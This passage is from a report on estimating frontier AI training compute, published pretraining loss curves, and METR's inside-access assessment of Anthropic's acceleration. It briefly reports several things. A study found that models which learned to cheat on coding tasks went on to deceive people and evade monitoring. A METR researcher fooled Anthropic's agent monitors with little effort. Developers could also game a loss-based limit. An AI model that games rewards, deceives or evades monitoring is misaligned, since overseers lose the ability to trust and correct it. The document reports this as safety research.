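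Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small, but the spending reports suggest an even lower figure. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, provides a rough minimum of 470,000 H100-equivalents.

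For Google, the main uncertainty is how much of its computing power goes to DeepMind. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had 3.4 million of them running, but DeepMind's share could have been from 32% to 67%. Epoch admits that choosing this range took "significant guesswork".

Capital spending can also understate how much a company spends on compute if the company rents most of it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, shows $482 million of spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Press reports put its spending on compute over the same six months at around $9 billion, nearly all of it rent.

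### The largest run Colossus 2 could support

In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre by power was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) relies heavily on SpaceX's S-1, which lists two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia chips and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Together their servers draw about 830 megawatts, and adding 14% for networking and other equipment gives 946. The images provide a partly independent check. The visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the gas turbines about 900.

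The power converts to a training run in four steps:

1. 946 megawatts ÷ 2,150 watts per chip ≈ 440,000 chips
2. 440,000 chips × 2.53 H100-equivalents each ≈ 1.11 million H100-equivalents
3. 1.11 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at peak speed
4. 2.2 × 10²¹ × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) × 40% utilisation ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The 40% is an assumption, the middle of Epoch's usual range for large runs. A developer would get about half as much compute if it used 16-bit numbers, or if it reached only 20% of the 8-bit peak, roughly what DeepSeek achieved with V3.

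| Model or claim | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Epoch AI estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7 hours |
| Llama 3.1-405B, from published inputs | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 hours |
| McCandlish's limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 1.3 days |
| GPT-4.5, middle hardware estimate | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 4 days |
| Grok-3, Epoch AI estimate | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 6 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Greenblatt's guess | 10²⁷ | 13 days |

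The site could therefore deliver more than seven times the largest figure in the table in 100 days. Outsiders don't know whether it has. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought in 2026, and data centres typically draw only 60–80% of their capacity.

The ranking has changed since September. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first in early November, with 1,037 megawatts, though its Amazon chips provide less computing capacity than the chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days on the same assumptions.

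### How developers divide and rent capacity

A developer can use the same total capacity for training runs of very different sizes. With the chips it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI thinks that roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to R&D, which would leave 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as they did in 2024, all the models OpenAI was finishing would have shared 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest of these totals is 20 times the lowest, although all three assume the same number of chips. The tenth is also an average over a year, so OpenAI could have given one run a much larger share for a few weeks.

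The same calculation puts Anthropic's capacity at about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. A run at McCandlish's limit of 10²⁶ would have used just over 1% of this, and a run of 10²⁷, Greenblatt's guess for Mythos, about 12%. Anthropic could easily have done either, so its capacity doesn't help determine which figure is right.

Renting makes it harder to tell which developer uses a site's computing capacity. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, but Anthropic has had the use of all of them since May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). An analyst who assumed that owners use their own sites would credit 276,000 H100-equivalents to the wrong developer. In other cases, outsiders can only guess who the user is. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this "speculative".

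Even a known contract price can leave the number of chips unclear. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for the use of 110,000 chips, probably equal to about 280,000 H100s. That would make Google's price $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. At that price, Anthropic's payment would cover 380,000 H100-equivalents, which is all of Colossus 1 and about 100,000 more. At $2 an hour, closer to what Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic's 2024 contracts, it would cover about 860,000.

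Capacity is also spread across sites, and Epoch AI links Anthropic to at least six that belong to three other companies. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips at a site are being used to train a model, run experiments or serve customers, or whether a developer has joined several sites for one training run. If it has, the largest site would not limit the size of the run.

### A gigawatt announced early

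Companies' announcements about the size of their clusters are sometimes wrong. On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", and promised 1.5 gigawatts by April. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's record for 13 January lists 239 megawatts of IT power.

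Musk's figure is too high even if power is defined more broadly. If Musk meant the whole facility, including cooling, the usual allowance of 40% would raise 239 megawatts to about 335. Adding Colossus 1 would still leave the total below a gigawatt. SpaceX later reported in its S-1 that the first cluster at Colossus 2 draws about 210 megawatts. The second cluster does not appear in Epoch's timeline until April, when the site had 490 megawatts of IT power instead of the promised 1.5 gigawatts. The site reached 946 megawatts in June.

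Musk had described a plan as if it were finished. Anyone who used his figure to estimate the largest possible training run that January would have got an answer about four times too high. The S-1 deserves more weight than his post because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors, but Epoch was right to also check the filing against the cooling and turbines.

### Testing compute estimates and forecasting new ones

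Capacity evidence is most useful for ruling out very high estimates, such as the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 384,000 a year later. If growth was steady, the whole fleet could have performed about 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP during 2024, at 40% utilisation and with 8-bit numbers throughout. GPT-4.5 would have needed three-quarters of that, in a year when OpenAI was also running ChatGPT and training other models. With 16-bit numbers, it would have needed more than the entire fleet could deliver. The 4 × 10²⁷ estimate is therefore almost certainly too high, whereas the middle hardware estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 6% of the 8-bit total.

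Chip counts can also support a stated figure. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 H100s, and the model's published parameter and token counts imply 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those chips would need about 70 days to perform that much computation, which is a plausible length for such a run. The check would not catch a modest misstatement, because a different utilisation or a longer run could account for the difference.

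Total computing capacity may be more useful than the compute of any one model for assessing a company as a whole, because it limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers the company can serve. Anthropic's capacity grew almost sixfold during 2025, by Epoch's central estimates. McCandlish's statement suggests that much of this growth did not go into larger final training runs, at least for most of the Claude models released in 2026.

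Data centres take long enough to build that outsiders can see new capacity coming. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would have the most computing capacity of any site in 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has slightly more than that. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, reached its planned 1 million H100-equivalents around the start of November, about a month after the date given in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Forecasts for sites further from completion are less dependable. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million after changing its assumptions about the chips.

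Contracts also give outsiders evidence of future computing capacity. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans its own data centres. Neither the lease total nor the $567 billion figure shows when the chips will arrive or how they will be used.

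Epoch AI also projected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, that would be 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The sites now under construction make a run of that size possible, but the projection assumes that developers will keep enlarging their biggest runs at the historical rate. Even if they do, the next leading model may use far less compute than the largest run, as GPT-5 probably did.

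## Published pretraining loss as a partial substitute

In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models going back several years. Neither company disclosed the training compute for those models. Reinforcement learning and tools do not affect pretraining loss, so it is a cleaner measure of pretraining than benchmark scores. But it reflects what a developer achieved with its compute, and outsiders cannot tell from it how much compute was used.

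### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation of loss, also called log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", does the same for the other tokens, and averages the negative natural logarithms. Here are two models with invented probabilities:

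| Token to predict | Model A: probability | Model A: loss | Model B: probability | Model B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Average | | 2.00 | | 1.77 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is about 7 for model A and 6 for model B. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

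*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. Storing a token takes one bit if the model gave it a 50% probability and 3.3 bits if the model gave it 10%.

A developer can lower its pretraining loss with more training compute or with better methods and data, so loss reflects effective compute, which combines the two. As with benchmark scores, an outsider can work out how much of an improvement came from better methods and data only if they also know how much compute grew.

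### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, along with that of an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of Pachocki's values. The last column converts each value into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming the values are per-token averages, as Raschka describes.

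| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

All of these values are much lower than the loss of about 2 typical for ordinary text, because code is more predictable. The values do not show which skills emerge at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted where on this scale particular capabilities would fall.

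Converting a fall in loss into a gain in effective compute requires knowing the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on that text. Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown. The table shows how much the estimated gain depends on the floor for the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, using the scaling law in which ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

| Assumed floor | Implied gain in effective compute |
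|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5-fold |
| 0.50 | 12-fold |
| 0.65 | 105-fold |

The scaling law comes from experiments on ordinary text and may not hold for OpenAI's code, so the true uncertainty is wider still. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by plotting the same losses against training compute, which Raschka says he would love to see. It would not have to reveal totals in FLOP. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it plotted loss against compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and a similar scale would let outsiders separate compute from methods.

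### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the data by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted one straight line to the earlier models and a steeper one to the later models, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the lines met in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Lowering its loss by 0.1 would have taken OpenAI four and a half years at the earlier rate, but would take less than eight months at the later one.

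The second line covers only about nine months and a handful of models. The first averages two different periods. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and he dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3.

In *gw's Shortform*, a forum post about METR's analysis, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for this pattern. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI had a backlog of better methods and far more chips than its last successful pretraining run had used, and could have applied both within months. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud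 and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for a large run because outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the sevenfold figure compares an unusually slow period with an unusually fast one. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over the four years since GPT-3.5 averages about 0.06 a year, which may be a better guide to the long-run rate. OpenAI's next few models should help show which rate will last. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, about a year at the four-year average, and nearly three years at METR's earlier rate. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, so a second fast period would not by itself show that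 the faster rate is permanent.

gw's explanation involves growth in both compute and efficiency, and the loss curve gives no indication of their shares. For an economist who wants to know whether a shortage of chips would slow progress, that is the missing piece.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned that the acceleration in the curve is an artifact of the measurement. One of his points is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it has not improved at anything else.

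Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this objection on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model, the version that exists after pretraining, on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture of text, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main results were about the same whichever collection he used. This makes it less likely that a shift towards code explains the whole acceleration at OpenAI, but OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the developers of these models did. OpenAI's own models may also have written some of the code in the test set, which would make that code easier for related models to predict.

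Mowshowitz also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published values correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o would equal 0.86 with the old one, and GPT-4o would have improved on GPT-4 by 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. A missing correction could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. It could not explain the steep fall in loss in 2026, since OpenAI had changed tokenizers two years earlier.

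Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact. The size and timing of the fall in loss support his view. A change in data or tokenizer could account for some of the fall, but the same models also made large gains on benchmarks and in mathematics.

### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and other developers to publish their losses, even if outsiders could not at first compare them between companies. Anthropic did so on 4 December, when Kaplan published a curve that begins with Claude 1 in 2023. 机器之心 reports that the curve ends with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors. The November model's overall capability score is also well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders thus learned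 before release about a substantial advance that a compute figure for the released models would not have revealed.

A lower loss on Anthropic's curve than on OpenAI's would not mean a better model, because each company measures loss on its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the units differ as well, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves. The units also affect the slopes, because converting a loss from natural-logarithm units to bits multiplies every value by 1.44. METR's ratio of 7.1 does not depend on the units, because it compares two parts of one curve. Calculating this ratio for Anthropic's curve would show whether its progress sped up as sharply as OpenAI's, but not which company was ahead.

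Differences in training data also make losses hard to compare, even when everyone uses the same test. A model whose training text resembles the test text has an advantage that may be unrelated to its general ability. Patel and Han had trained their small models on different datasets, so they compared them using benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed dataset, and accepted noisier results.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

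Kaplan also compared loss with the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), Anthropic's own version of the index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives his figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
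| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The OpenAI losses in the lower four rows come from OpenAI's own test, so they are comparable with each other but not with Anthropic's. From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed while AECI rose by 22 points. If AECI points are worth about as much as points on Epoch AI's index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scores 130, that gain is equivalent to roughly 160 times as much training compute. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3.

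Ivanov's experiment indicates how common this is. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for tokenizer differences. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would have happened without any improvement in loss.

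The same formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Compute explained less than half of the variation in the study by Mertens and colleagues, but they covered 809 models and a single benchmark, while Ivanov had only 19 models, all reasoning models. An assessor who knows a model's loss and release date may therefore be able to predict its overall score fairly well, provided that its developer does a typical amount of post-training for the time. The prediction would fail badly for a pair like o3 and GPT-4.5, which came out within a few months of each other.

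### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the curve to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to basing a limit on it. These objections also bear on how far an outsider should rely on a published loss.

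His first objection is that loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. He points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3 (凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, 2026).

He also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse, without weakening the model, by changing how they train it or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter "z" could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A less obvious version would give every token containing "z" a probability of one in a billion, so that each added about 20.7 to the total. If one token in 100 contained the letter, the average loss would rise by about 0.2,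 taking a model from 0.76 to about 0.97, close to GPT-3.5.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and datasets to look for such tricks, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities return. They admit that it could be hard to decide what counts as a trick, for instance if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. OpenAI and Anthropic were under no limit when they published their curves, so they had little reason to make their losses look worse. If Pachocki's proposal took effect, they would have a reason to do so, and the published figures would become less informative for everyone else.

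Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects this with an Anthropic study from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

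Pachocki had already conceded four weaknesses in the proposal, which Larsen and colleagues list: companies are difficult to compare, a given loss is not linked to any specific test of danger, advances outside pretraining are omitted, and the floor is unknown. They consider the first fairly easy to fix, since a third party could build one dataset and test every company's models on it. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force and could apply them all at once if it ended. They still support the proposal as a start. Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies' chief scientists therefore agree that loss is not enough by itself, and differ mainly over how much to rely on it.

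### What the losses suggest about particular models

The published losses support some earlier guesses about how OpenAI built its models. Epoch AI believed OpenAI made o1 by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, and the two have the same loss, as they would if they shared a base model. Equal loss doesn't prove they do, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses and nobody suggests they are the same model. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, in which OpenAI applied heavy post-training to a model with less pretraining than GPT-4.5, also looks more likely, because months later GPT-5.2 still had a loss close to GPT-4's, which was higher than GPT-4.5's.

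It is hard to separate compute from methods when the compute figure is an outside estimate, as with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 3.1 × 10²⁶, about eight times as much. But with the floors assumed above, the fall in loss from 0.904 to 0.876 corresponds to only 1.3 to 1.9 times as much effective compute. Taken at face value, this would mean that OpenAI used its compute about four to six times less efficiently for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o.

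That may be partly true, since OpenAI's pretraining was apparently in trouble at the time. But GPT-4.5 also scored ten AECI points more than GPT-4o, which is roughly what a tenfold increase in compute would be expected to produce. The compute estimates could be wrong, GPT-4o could have seen a larger share of code, or the scaling law could be a poor fit for OpenAI's test. If OpenAI published the compute of both models, an outsider could rule out an error in the estimates. A curve of loss against compute on the same code would show whether the scaling law fits.

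Anthropic's disclosures come a little closer to the combination outsiders need, because McCandlish gave his upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same day that Kaplan published the loss curve. If McCandlish had said which models were under the limit, readers could have looked up the losses Anthropic reached with at most that much compute.

Outsiders also have to trust the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic report for GPT and Claude models, because the companies measured them on private code and do not release the base models they tested. By contrast, Ivanov could measure the loss of open-weight models himself because anyone can download them, and he published his code so that others can repeat the work.

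## What evaluators with inside access can check and publish

In autumn 2026, METR used inside access to Anthropic's records and staff to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and why. To answer the second question, METR needed compute figures that Anthropic does not publish.

### Levels of access

| Access | What evaluators can learn about capability | What evaluators can learn about compute |
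|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How released models score on any test | Rough estimates from price, speed and scores |
| Private documents and written answers | The developer's internal results, and whether its public summary matches them | The figure the developer states |
| Records and interviews | Scores of unreleased models, and when staff began using them | The compute of individual runs and its growth, as the developer recorded them |
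| Work inside the company | How internal models and systems behave, if the developer allows tests | Possibly the logs behind the developer's figure |

Testers with only the public interface can measure a model's performance but cannot confirm its training compute. One measure of performance is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do software tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. METR has estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6.

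Private documents let an evaluator check a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence in the report, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. An evaluator who received a compute figure privately could check whether it was consistent with the other documents, but not whether those documents were accurate.

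Evaluators who work inside a company get the deepest access, but usually for a particular task. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. This was an important safety finding, but it didn't concern training compute.

At least one published plan for outside access mentions compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such measures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has also committed to hosting embedded evaluators.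 But an evaluator could confirm how a company divides its compute among uses without learning how much went into any particular model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

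Anthropic supplied an unusual range of records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, "training compute in each domain", benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also mentions staffing data and employee surveys.

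The access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR's scores for those models therefore came from Anthropic. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving capabilities and safety work. According to Bot Mutiny, it did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

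### How much faster the models improved

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores.

| Basis | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
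|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models or how the index is built. According to Brinsa, the estimate is sensitive to the assumed distribution of task difficulty. When a new model solves problems that no earlier model could solve, its gain on the index depends on how much harder those problems were. There are few results from which to estimate this, especially now that the best models answer nearly every question correctly on many older benchmarks. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

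Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are.

Including internal models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz explains that with only released models, someone could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. The newer internal models make that harder to argue, and including them raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9.

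A month later, Kaplan published AECI scores for internal and released models, which gave readers a rough check. According to figures in 机器之心, Anthropic's score rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 140.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 16 points a year. It then rose from 169.9 with Fable 5 in June 2026 to 186.3 with an internal model in November, or about 39 points a year. The later rate is 2.5 times the earlier one, which is within METR's interval, although two pairs of models are a weak basis for a trend.

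### Ruling out faster growth in training compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in progress after October 2025. Training compute had been growing for years, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth rate had risen. An evaluator who knows how much compute successive training runs used can check this by comparing the growth rates before and after that date.

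If AECI had been rising by 16 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high would add about 14 points in a year. A tenfold increase in compute adds about ten points on Epoch AI's index, so if AECI behaves similarly, 14 more points would take about 25 times as much compute. A developer whose training compute had been growing fivefold a year would instead have needed to increase it about 125-fold in a year. METR would have noticed an increase that large even in records with substantial errors.

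The public evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. McCandlish's upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models is only about three times Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview would be only a 30-fold increase in 14 months. But outsiders have only an estimate, an upper limit for unnamed models and a guess, while METR had internal records covering the period.

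### The 80% share for AI

METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI helping with research. If Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before, AI would have added 80% of the old rate and other factors 20%, so without AI's help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast.

METR called this share substantially uncertain and did not derive it from a formula. It thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Interviews with Anthropic's staff provided some support, though staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging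 system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) tests whether such a large effect is plausible by calculating how much AI would have to speed up researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast. With training compute growing fivefold a year and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold yearly efficiency gains, the figure would be 2.7.

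Better methods also require experiments, which need compute as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that the two inputs matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If compute does not grow faster, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. She assumes efficiency gains speed up by two to three times, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to around ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

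That is close to the 12-fold speed-up staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports METR's 80%. People often misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra calculated what AI would have to do to cause a doubling, which doesn't show that it did.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic alone decided which non-public information to remove from the published assessment. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material, so readers know that most of METR's most informative evidence is missing.

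METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

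Readers can examine the AECI analysis but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, which Cotra says Anthropic redacted. They also have to trust METR's judgement that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. The redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. METR also disclosed that it faces pressure not to criticise redactions, because doing so could jeopardise its future access.

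Inside access does not always lead to heavy redaction. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. They may have redacted less here because evidence about how a company supervises its agents is less useful to competitors than evidence about why models improve.

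### The August risk report

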